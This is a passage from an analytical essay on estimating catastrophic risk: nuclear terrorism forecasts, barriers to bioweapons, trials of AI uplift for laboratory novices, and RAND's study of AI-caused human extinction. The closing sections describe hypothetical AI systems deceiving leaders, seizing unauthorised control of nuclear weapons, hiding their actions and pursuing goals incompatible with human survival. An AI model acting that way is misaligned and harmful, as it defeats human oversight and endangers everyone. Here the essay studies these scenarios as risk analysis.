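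Events with a 2 per cent chance sometimes happen, so Trump's victory does not prove that the original forecast was bad. The clearer mistake was in the figures for the fifth and sixth stages. If Trump had already won four contests, he was a much stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and those figures did not reflect this. Even people who know they should use conditional probabilities find it hard to imagine being that surprised and to adjust far enough.

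Yudkowsky also objects to how people choose the stages and numbers. They overlook ways around a stage, and they prefer moderate probabilities because 95 per cent sounds overconfident. Multiplying enough moderate probabilities will make anything look impossible. A motivated sceptic can also keep adding stages to lower the result.

Some of this applies to Mueller. He says that he could have made his list longer, and that one of his barriers, whether insiders deliver genuine and usable material, could as easily have been three. If the chance of overcoming each barrier is one in two, that split would cut the final probability to a quarter of its previous value, although the actual risk would be unchanged. In a sound estimate, dividing a barrier into three should raise the probability for each part so that the product stays the same.

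Yudkowsky recommends never reasoning this way. The programmer Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) would work, and Yudkowsky called his estimate an egregious example of such reasoning. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman disagreed with this advice. He had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, and he could see no important alternative route. He added that businesses routinely estimate how many people will complete a purchase by multiplying the share who get through each step, and that they do better this way than by guessing the total.

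Kaufman is right that the method can work, but a business can usually count how many customers drop out at each step, while nobody has watched even one group go through Mueller's list. Writing out the steps is still useful because it exposes assumptions that a single overall guess would hide, but the final probability, found by multiplying the estimates for each step, deserves much less trust than the list.

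Adding up routes can mislead in the opposite direction, as the pseudonymous writer TFD argues in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. If someone lists ten separate ways for a disaster to happen and gives each a modest-sounding 5 per cent, the total is 50 per cent. If the true figure for each is 1 per cent, the total should have been 10 per cent. TFD observes that people rarely do this sum openly and instead just say that there are many ways for the disaster to happen, leaving the listener to overestimate its probability.

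For a terrorist bomb, most of the alternative routes differ only in how the group gets its material or weapon. Suppose there are three independent ways to get the material, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. A group that can try all three has a 27 per cent chance of getting it, nearly triple the chance from one attempt, but it still has to build the device and deliver it. Counting these as three separate routes to a destroyed city wrongly treats those later barriers as separate too, when all three routes share them.

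### Replies from Allison and Bunn

Allison also says that Mueller's list includes steps the group would already have completed or would not need. A group might recruit its specialists before it tried to buy any material, and it would not need a technically skilled team waiting in the target country. If five of the twenty barriers did not apply, the chance of success, at one in two per barrier, would rise from about one in a million to one in 33,000.

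The objection about unnecessary steps is sound, but the one about completed steps partly depends on what counts as an attempt. If the analyst starts counting only when a group has its specialists, each attempt is more likely to succeed, but there are fewer attempts because many groups never get that far. The risk over a decade is the same under either definition, provided the analyst uses one throughout.

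In 2006, before Mueller's calculation, Bunn calculated a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack in a decade. According to *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*, a commentary from the security think tank BASIC, he assumed two plausible groups, each with a 30 per cent chance of attempting to acquire a weapon or material in a given year. That is about six attempts a decade, so an overall risk of 29 per cent implies that each attempt has roughly a one in eighteen chance of ending in an explosion.

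Bunn's six attempts a decade isn't far from Mueller's "dozen or so", so the two men disagree almost entirely about an attempt's chance of success. Bunn puts that chance at one in eighteen, which is equivalent to a chance of about 87 per cent of passing each of Mueller's twenty barriers, if all are equally difficult. Mueller uses 50 per cent. One could reasonably find 50 per cent too low for an experienced organisation that chooses its moment, and 87 per cent too high for a series of amateurs and criminals who all have to keep a secret.

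Bunn's inputs are weak too. He gave a group that turned to the black market a 20 per cent chance of obtaining material. The main historical evidence for this figure was the failed attempts of al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bunn acknowledged this limitation. A contributor to the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2007), who described Bunn as a friend, called the calculation detailed and plausible but noted that Bunn did not claim it was definitive.

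Allison notes that Bunn's 29 per cent matches the average answer in a poll of security experts commissioned by Senator Richard Lugar. The match is weaker evidence than it seems because the experts were estimating the chance of any nuclear explosion, though most expected terrorists to be responsible. Like Bunn, they also had no past cases of successful nuclear terrorism to draw on.

### Skill as a barrier

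Allison cites American weapons designers who thought that building a crude bomb would be easy for anyone who had the material. He also cites a presidential commission, which reported in 2005 that American intelligence agencies believed al-Qaeda could make a crude device if it obtained the material. On this view, obtaining the material is by far the most important barrier, and governments should concentrate on locking it up.

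An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that this underrates tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and from working alongside others who have it. The Soviet Union had American designs from the spy Klaus Fuchs and an active nuclear programme, and its scientists still had serious trouble reproducing the bomb. British scientists had worked on the American project itself and ran into similar problems at home. In both countries the work had the character of inventing the weapon again. (The same question about tacit knowledge is central to the dispute over biological weapons.)

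These governments wanted reliable weapons for an arsenal, while a terrorist group might accept something much cruder. The governments' difficulties are therefore better evidence that documents are not enough than that a small group could never succeed. But the designers Allison quotes may underestimate how hard the work is, because people who have had a skill for decades tend to forget how long it took to learn.

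Mueller's arithmetic also accounts poorly for skill. He counts making the device as only one or two of the twenty barriers, so it gets about as much weight as avoiding the neighbours' curiosity. If a typical group has a one in a hundred chance of building a working device, giving every barrier the same probability obscures the most important one.

The two sides are closer on this point than their forecasts suggest. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) wrote that terrorists have mostly been "technically challenged" and that organisational capability seems to be their weak point. He worries that this could change quickly, because very few people were responsible for al-Qaeda's most skilful work. He credits one man with planning the 11 September 2001 attacks and another with the group's advances in bomb-making.

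### Estimates nine orders of magnitude apart

Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found expert estimates ranging from one in three billion (Mueller) to more than one in two (Allison). They describe both as annual probabilities, but Mueller's is for a single attempt and Allison's is for a decade.

Converting Mueller's odds per attempt to odds per decade narrows the gap somewhat. If there are a dozen attempts in a decade, his one in 3.5 billion becomes about one in 290 million, still about eight orders of magnitude below Allison's estimate. His more generous figure of one in a million per attempt becomes one in 87,000, about 44,000 times lower than Allison's. Experts who differ by this much are making different kinds of estimates, rather than the same kind with more or less care.

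Downes and Hobbs explain the disagreement by looking at how probabilities are estimated. An insurer can estimate the probability of a road accident by counting past ones. When an event has too few precedents for this, an expert can still state a degree of belief, guided by the known frequencies of similar events. They argue that the events similar to nuclear terrorism are so few and so different that no expert, however experienced, can do this well. They call nuclear terrorism a "virtual risk", a term from the risk researcher John Adams, and think that putting a number on it gives a false impression of knowledge.

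Like Brown and Cox, they object that such calculations ignore how attackers respond to defences. When airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which killed about as many people. The calculations are also circular, because an analyst has to understand a group's whole plan to estimate the chance that it will try the black market, and the model was supposed to help work out that plan.

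They recommend using models to organise the discussion and find exactly where experts disagree, so that research can concentrate on those points, instead of using them to produce a headline probability. They want groups of experts instead of individuals, models in which attackers and defenders respond to each other, and separate models for separate parts of the problem. Comparing Bunn with Mueller in this way shows that counting the groups that might attempt nuclear terrorism would do little to settle their argument, and that evidence about how such attempts fail would do much more.

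Downes and Hobbs probably go too far when they use an alien invasion as a typical example of a virtual risk. Nobody has any data on aliens, but governments have records of thefts, seizures and state weapons programmes, which are relevant to parts of the nuclear terrorism problem even if they cannot settle all of it. A government also has to set a budget, whether or not it states a probability. It can at least use the first section's comparison of cost with loss to ask how low the probability would have to be before a precaution stopped being worth its cost.

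The answer affects how much prevention is worth. Allison cites a RAND estimate that a nuclear explosion at a Californian port would cause more than $3 trillion in immediate indirect costs worldwide. If the chance of such an explosion is one in 87,000 per decade, preventing that loss is worth about $34 million over ten years. Governments spent billions on nuclear security between 2010 and 2016 alone. But Mueller seems to put less faith in that exact probability than some of his readers do. He supports securing fissile material, calls the American programme to do so in Russia generally desirable and rather inexpensive, and says that the terrorists' odds are poor partly because of current policy.

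### The one percent doctrine

A government that takes a tiny probability too seriously can also do great harm. In 2001 American officials learned that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Vice President Dick Cheney concluded that if there was even a 1 per cent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a bomb, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

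A 1 per cent chance of losing a city is worth investigating, and worth spending a good deal to reduce. But treating 1 per cent as 100 makes every response look a hundred times as valuable as it is. Allison estimates that a bomb in midtown Manhattan at noon would kill half a million people, so a 1 per cent chance of that amounts to 5,000 expected deaths. A war that removed the danger but killed 100,000 people would therefore kill twenty times as many people as it saved on average, yet a government that treated the attack as certain would believe the war had saved a net 400,000 lives.

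With these figures, the war breaks even when the chance of the attack is 20 per cent. Allison wrote in 2009 that the difference between a 1 per cent and a 20 per cent likelihood is "relatively insignificant" when deciding how to respond. He is right about cheap measures such as better locks and guards, which would be worth buying at either likelihood. But for a war, the difference can decide whether it saves more lives than it takes.

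Mueller's main example of the harm is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In his Cato chapter, he describes it as a war to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Its supporters argued for it almost entirely by citing the danger that Saddam Hussein would develop such weapons and perhaps pass them to terrorists. Well over 100,000 people died, which Mueller compares to the tolls of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He also cites 1994, when the Clinton administration was apparently prepared to fight North Korea over its nuclear programme, although the Pentagon estimated that a full-scale war could kill a million people.

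Neither case is a pure test of the doctrine. Many who favoured invading Iraq thought Saddam was quite likely to get a bomb, so they erred in their estimate as well as in their response to it. The war also had other motives, and the Korean war that Mueller describes did not happen. But Iraq does show that acting on a false alarm can be as deadly as the attack it was meant to prevent. Joseph Cirincione, an arms control analyst, began his reply to Mueller by agreeing that people very often exaggerate threats to American security, with undesirable consequences.

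An aggressive response can also increase the risk. Allison's 2018 list of developments that made nuclear terrorism more likely includes American air strikes and raids in seven Muslim-majority countries, because these gave more people a motive for revenge. The doctrine does not account for such effects. If someone imagined a 1 per cent chance that an invasion would lead to a nuclear attack, it would require the government to treat that as certain too.

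### What the absence of an attack shows

Allison bet colleagues $51 to their $49 that there would be an act of nuclear terrorism by the end of 2014, and lost. He argued in 2018 that his estimate had not been wrong, since a coin weighted 51 to 49 in favour of heads will often land tails. He then put the chance of an attack in the decade ending in 2024 at 51 per cent or more, and that decade also passed without one.

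He is right that a single failed forecast at roughly even odds is weak evidence, but he exaggerates when he says it would take a lifetime of quiet decades to show he was wrong. Each quiet decade adds to the evidence. If the chance of an attack was 51 per cent in each decade, the chance of two decades without one was about 24 per cent. Someone who initially thought Allison's figure and a negligible one equally likely should now think the negligible one about four times as likely.

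In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told Congress that American and European cities faced a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion every year. At that rate, the chance of getting through the next nineteen years without one was between 1 and 2 per cent, so the quiet years are strong evidence against his estimate. They are much weaker evidence against Bunn's estimate of 29 per cent a decade, which implies an even chance of two quiet decades. They give no basis for choosing between one in a thousand per decade and one in a billion, because both make two quiet decades almost certain.

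Allison's forecast also applied only if governments stayed on the path they were following in 2004, and they did not. By his account, the United States and its partners killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders, removed all weapons-usable material from more than a dozen countries, and shut down or converted more than 50 civilian research reactors. The absence of a nuclear terrorist attack may therefore be partly due to governments taking the threat seriously, just as Germany lacked control of the air in 1940 because Fighter Command contested it. Mueller objects that such a condition makes the forecast impossible to disprove, since nobody can say exactly what "the current path" was. Both points are fair, and they make the forecast harder to test than a bet at 51 to 49 suggests.

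It is also uncertain how many groups have tried to get nuclear weapons. Mueller thinks that terrorists have shown little interest in them, perhaps because those who looked into it found it too difficult. Allison relies on the 9/11 Commission's finding that al-Qaeda had tried to acquire or make them for at least ten years. If serious attempts were rare, two decades without an attack are little evidence of how well the barriers work. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to buy material and failed, but two failures would have been the most likely result even if each group had the 20 per cent chance of success that Bunn assumed.

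## Biological weapons: practical skill as a barrier

Besides trying to buy nuclear material, Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme outside a government. Much of what the public knows about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* by Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011), for which a team under former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig interviewed leading members of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the project, summarises the findings in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

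### A failed programme and a lethal attack

By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and around two dozen properties in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological work had studied veterinary medicine and then pursued doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a doctor.

The cult also went years without being stopped. Police arrested three of its leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The leaders expected a raid and dismantled their weapons facilities, but resumed work in 1992. When neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, police took samples but did not test them until after the subway attack of 1995.

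In 1990 the cult released what it believed was a biological weapon near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill and the authorities noticed nothing. The cult tried a second agent in 1993, again without harming anyone, although some birds and pets may have died. Several members were accidentally exposed and were unharmed.

Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a harmful strain of either organism. Even with a harmful strain, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it. If it had succeeded, its members would almost certainly have exposed themselves, and their crude methods of release would have made few other people ill. Overcoming any one of these obstacles would have left the others in place, as with Mueller's barriers to a nuclear bomb.

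The cult was also working on chemical weapons and came to rely on them. On 20 March 1995 it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Danzig attributed the difference between the two programmes to the kind of skill each needed. At the launch of the study, he said that biology requires "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow the recipe, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

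Sceptics of bioterrorism cite Aum because it failed despite its money and scientists. The cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to agree with them, concluding that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their efforts. People who worry about bioterrorism cite the same case because the cult kept trying after each failure and eventually killed people. Bleek attributes its failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better.

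Both readings are sound. An analyst in 1993 who said that Aum could not make an effective biological weapon would have been right. But the police would have been badly wrong to leave the cult alone for that reason, because it could kill people with nerve gas instead. The gas did less harm than Asahara wanted. It does not spread from person to person, so the sceptics' argument still holds against the fear of a deliberately started epidemic.

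### Why secrecy makes skill harder to get

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that bioweapons programmes are slow and expensive and rarely achieve what their sponsors expect, however much they spend. She considers knowledge, especially tacit knowledge, the main obstacle, and access to material a lesser one. According to a summary of an interview with her by George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, even a thorough understanding of the civilian uses of the organisms involved doesn't easily turn into expertise in weapons.

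The head of Aum's biological weapons programme had trained with viruses and had no practical experience with bacteria, so judging him by his years of study would have overestimated his practical skill.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, stresses that success depends on how managers divide the work and whether staff can learn from one another. She finds the same constraints in small programmes, including Aum's and South Africa's, as in large ones. Secrecy makes these constraints worse. A scientist whose experiment fails would normally ask a colleague who has seen the problem before, but in a secret programme that colleague may not be allowed to know what the experiment is for. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared that investigators could trace an order, which probably contributed to its lack of a harmful strain.

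A lack of practical skill is a stronger barrier than a shortage of equipment, because spending more does not remove it. As in a nuclear plot, each extra recruit is another person who could reveal the plan.

One way AI models could weaken the barrier is by letting a member of a secret group ask for help without recruiting anyone or explaining the problem to a colleague. The developer may notice the questions if the model runs on the developer's computers, but not if the model is one that anyone can download and run privately.

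### Can people learn or buy the skill?

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and base their estimates on their own laboratory experience.

| Skill | Time a beginner needs |
|---|---|
| Basic manual technique | Days with supervision, weeks without |
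| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers, but argue that the simplest path to causing harm requires only the basic skills, which many students and amateurs learn. American universities award more than 130,000 degrees a year in biology and related subjects, and some 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, enter one international biological engineering competition each year.

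Olvera takes the difficulty more seriously in *Tacit Knowledge*. She compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, trades that people learn beside someone who already practises them, and notes that students can need more than fifty attempts to get even a basic action right. That is compatible with Jia and colleagues' estimate of days or weeks, since a student can make fifty attempts in a few days. They disagree instead about which skills a dangerous project requires. Jia and colleagues' answer is hard to check in public, because a full defence of it would come close to a set of instructions.

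An actor might also buy skill instead of learning it. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent. Nobody had to learn to do those experiments by hand. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that new tools, including AI, require new expertise to solve the problems they create. The laboratory's owner can also ask what a customer is making, so buying skill is more useful to an actor with a plausible cover story than to one who has to hide.

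### A trial with 153 novices

By early 2025, AI models were beating specialists on written tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into successful laboratory work. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the difference a tool makes to a person's chance of completing a task.

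*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how much AI models help novices with practical biology. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the filters against dangerous questions switched off. Before being assigned to a group, everyone had a four-hour lesson in using AI models.

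Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five harmless tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The researchers gave them goals but no procedures, and the assessors did not know who had used AI. The main measure, fixed in advance, was the share who completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

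This does not show that AI made people worse. So few people succeeded that one or two more successes in either group could have reversed the order. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and the much lower actual rates removed most of the trial's ability to detect a difference. They calculated afterwards that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 12.4 per cent.

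Partial results looked better for AI. In one task, keeping cells alive and growing, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. More people in the AI group than in the other group also reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

To use more of this information, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would succeed unaided, this implies that about 14 would succeed with AI, with a range from 7 to 26. The range therefore includes both fewer successes with AI and more than twice as many. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves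 less weight than one fixed beforehand.

In the same statistical model, the estimated gain for completing all three core tasks was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Compounding the per-task estimate of 1.42 over three tasks would instead make success nearly 2.9 times as likely. As with the nuclear barriers, multiplying an average can give a very different answer from estimating the whole sequence.

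So the trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models have a very large effect on novices, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter to a government. It also made people less worried. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 forecasters with strong records and 47 specialists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Respondents expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed, which overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them.

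Five beginners in the internet group completed the core tasks without AI in 39 four-hour sessions, about four working weeks. This does not mean that they could have made a weapon, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to acquire materials or join the steps into one project. But it is too strong to say that novices cannot do this work. A determined person could also take much longer and study at home, which the trial did not allow.

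### What held the novices back

The low completion rates seemed to support the view that tacit knowledge is a barrier. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos can show a technique rather than only describe it.

But a later study by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), found that bad advice was also to blame. It examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for one difficult task, part of which was a planning problem that participants could solve entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people as choosing the right materials, of whom only 12 went on to succeed. It seemed that most had known what to do but had failed at the practical work.

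Many of the 56 had requested several things, some of them wrong, and only 29 went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent, about twice the rate that the original figures suggested. That is probably too high for the whole group, because the other participants might have failed at the bench anyway, and those who planned well may have been more capable in general. Still, wrong answers from models caused some of the failures that looked like a lack of manual skill. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

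The cause matters because people acquire manual skill about as slowly as they did in 1995, while the quality of a model's advice can change with the next release. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. The newer models also cope better with badly worded questions. The 2025 result does not measure these systems. Two new models became available during the trial, too late to help much, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

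A better model helps only if people can use it well. On a test of 322 virology problems, according to the Hindustan Times article, specialists averaged 22 per cent and novices with AI help scored 28. The latest models alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. The novices may have used older models, which would explain some of the gap, but they probably also asked poor questions or rejected good answers. In the trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for a model to examine. These habits could improve with practice, even if the models stayed the same.

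### Newer studies and the developers' thresholds

Later evidence comes mostly from computer tasks and written plans. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study of eight sets of computer tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, a far larger effect than the laboratory estimate. The gap would make sense if AI helps much more with information than with manual skill, but the two studies also used different tasks and models.

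Sample size need not always be as limiting as it was in 2025. For a study of a pre-release model, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes inviting more than 7,000 people and ending up with 527 usable test teams in four domains. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

A small study can also give too much reassurance. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which novices wrote plans with help from either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Reflection acknowledges that the sample was small and affected by one outlier, and that the result was not statistically significant, but still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". The trial compared one model with another, so it cannot easily establish that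 neither helps, and a sample too small to detect an effect is poor evidence that there isn't one. No one tested whether the plans would work, either. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This approach puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. Being unable to rule out a danger is a much weaker finding than observing one, so a company can add safeguards on the same evidence that leads a sceptic to say nobody has demonstrated any danger.

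Anthropic went further in June 2026, in the system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It judged that a lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons had been reached, but not a higher one, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. It wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

This is compatible with the 2025 trial, which tested older models on people with almost no experience or resources. But it is a company's judgement of its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat most of the work behind it. The claim that "AI can help make biological weapons" is also too vague to confirm or deny, because it does not distinguish between the two thresholds of helping a capable team reproduce something known and helping it invent something new.

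### Who the barrier still stops

For novices working alone, the skill barrier remains substantial. About 94 per cent of participants in the 2025 trial did not complete a simplified version of the work in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. A defender could reasonably give any one novice a very low chance of success, but has to consider all novices, who far outnumber people with the training. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who fears that if enough malicious people gain an easy way to kill millions, one of them will eventually use it.

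How much this matters depends on the size of the uplift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people want to carry out a biological attack and ten of them are trained. Each novice has a one in a million chance of success and each trained person one in a thousand, so each group contributes about 0.01 expected attacks. If AI makes novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed, their contribution rises to only 0.014, but a tenfold increase would raise it to 0.1 and make them the main danger. The 2025 trial is good evidence against a tenfold effect for the models available in summer 2025, but nobody has shown that the same limit applies to later models.

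Dismissing the threat from novices therefore requires regular testing. Luca Righetti, another senior author of the trial, proposes in METR's article that researchers run such studies about twice a year. The first cost $1.9 million, so two would cost $3.8 million. A loss of $1 trillion is a modest estimate for a serious pandemic. At that figure, the studies would be worth their cost if the precautions they prompted lowered the yearly probability of such a pandemic by one in 260,000, leaving aside the cost of the precautions.

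Trained individuals are much harder to dismiss. They already have some of the missing skill, and they can ask better questions and recognise a wrong answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do. The 2025 trial provides little support for this idea. Half its participants came from biological fields, and prior experience of biology made no clear difference to how much AI helped in the cell-growing task. But Hong and colleagues could check this only for that task, because too few people succeeded at the later ones. Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice either, and people with real laboratory skills might benefit more. Righetti expects studies of experts to be much harder to design.

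History is less reassuring here as well. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread biological weapons of this kind, Aum's and the anthrax letters sent to American politicians and media in 2001. The letters killed five people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army research laboratory had sent them, though he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, one man with years of relevant practice succeeded where Aum, a rich organisation without that practice, had failed. The strongest protection against people like him is their intent, since few of them want to kill anyone.

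Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is a reason to expect state bioweapons programmes to face delays and produce disappointing results, and to distrust claims that a government could produce an effective weapon quickly. It doesn't justify ignoring these programmes, because a state can train people for a decade and keep a team together after repeated failures. States also come closest to Anthropic's description of a well-resourced actor. Defenders can't count on advance warning, because foreign intelligence can photograph a building but has no comparable way to tell whether the people inside have learned to do the work.

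## RAND's study of whether AI could cause human extinction

The dispute over AI and biological weapons is mostly about people using AI to kill other people. Some researchers also fear that an AI system could itself cause human extinction. In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation famous for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether that could happen, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon.

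Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, summarised the project in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because people seemed too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. The team counted only the death of every human as extinction, so a collapse of civilisation that left survivors did not qualify. It asked whether an AI system could succeed and left aside whether it would try. The Australian planners of 1987 had also focused on capability.

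One convincing scenario would refute a hypothesis of this kind, but finding flaws in fifty scenarios would not prove it, because a fifty-first might work. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis harder to refute, since a scenario that might or might not work doesn't count against it. The hypothesis also puts the burden of proof on people who see a danger, whereas the AI companies that strengthened their precautions against biological weapons in 2025 had put it on people who doubt the danger.

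### Three ways to kill everyone

Human extinction would be hard to cause. *Extinction of the human species*, an academic review, explains that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. It would also have to overcome people's ability to learn about the threat and respond. Vermeer's team considered nuclear war, disease and climate change.

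For nuclear war, the RAND researchers supposed that an AI system could launch all 12,000-plus warheads that nine countries hold. The explosions could not reach everyone. Even if they set fire to the most fuel-dense areas on the planet, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population.

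The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the full report at length, lists three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could build AI into its decisions about nuclear weapons, AI could deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical signals, or it could gain control of the weapons without authorisation. RAND's team still found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". The calculation already assumes that the AI system can use every warhead, so a more intelligent system would not change the result, though a much larger stockpile might.

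A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, a disease would have to spare no more than about one person in 1.6 million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the attacker would have to kill them another way. The team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out.

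The RAND team did not think ordinary climate change could cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases much more potent than carbon dioxide, and these gases last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

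Vermeer notes that a few hundred megatons is less than annual global plastic production, but plastic is one of the world's largest industries. Making 300 megatons over thirty years would require making ten million tonnes a year, which would be very hard to conceal from international monitors.

The team acknowledged that an attacker could also combine methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two disasters each leave one person in 1,000 alive. If chance decided who survived each one, about 8,000 people would survive both. But remote communities would have the best chance in either disaster, and if the same people survived both, about 8 million would remain. Combining methods is therefore most dangerous when the attacker directs one at the people the other missed. The team's example was a pathogen followed by nuclear strikes on the surviving population centres. They also warned that a small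 surviving population could die out in the next natural catastrophe.

Vermeer concluded that each scenario would be "immensely challenging to carry out", but that extinction was "not completely out of the realm of possibility". None of the scenarios could happen by accident.

### Four things an AI system would need

The team identified four capabilities that an AI system would need to cause extinction:

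- an objective to cause it;
- control over the key physical systems, such as the means to launch nuclear weapons or manufacture chemicals;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without humans to support it.

The RAND researchers concluded that an AI system would need all four capabilities to cause human extinction. If they are right, a defender who could reliably deny AI any one of these capabilities could dismiss the scenario, so it is important to know whether each is necessary.

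Somebody has to have the objective of causing human extinction, but it could be a person rather than an AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts: people using very powerful AI as a weapon, and people losing control of it. A doomsday cult, for example, could have the objective and use AI for the skills it lacked.

An AI system might also cause extinction while pursuing another goal, much as people have wiped out species by clearing land for farms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans in all intellectual capacities). Its essay *Takeover Not Required* warns of goals that are "not compatible with human survival", a broader category than goals that include killing everyone. Vermeer's team thought that extinction had to be deliberate because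 the attacker would have to keep pursuing survivors and hiding what it was doing. This argument is good as long as people can flee or fight back, but it is weaker against a system that nobody can stop and that is slowly making the planet uninhabitable in pursuit of another goal.

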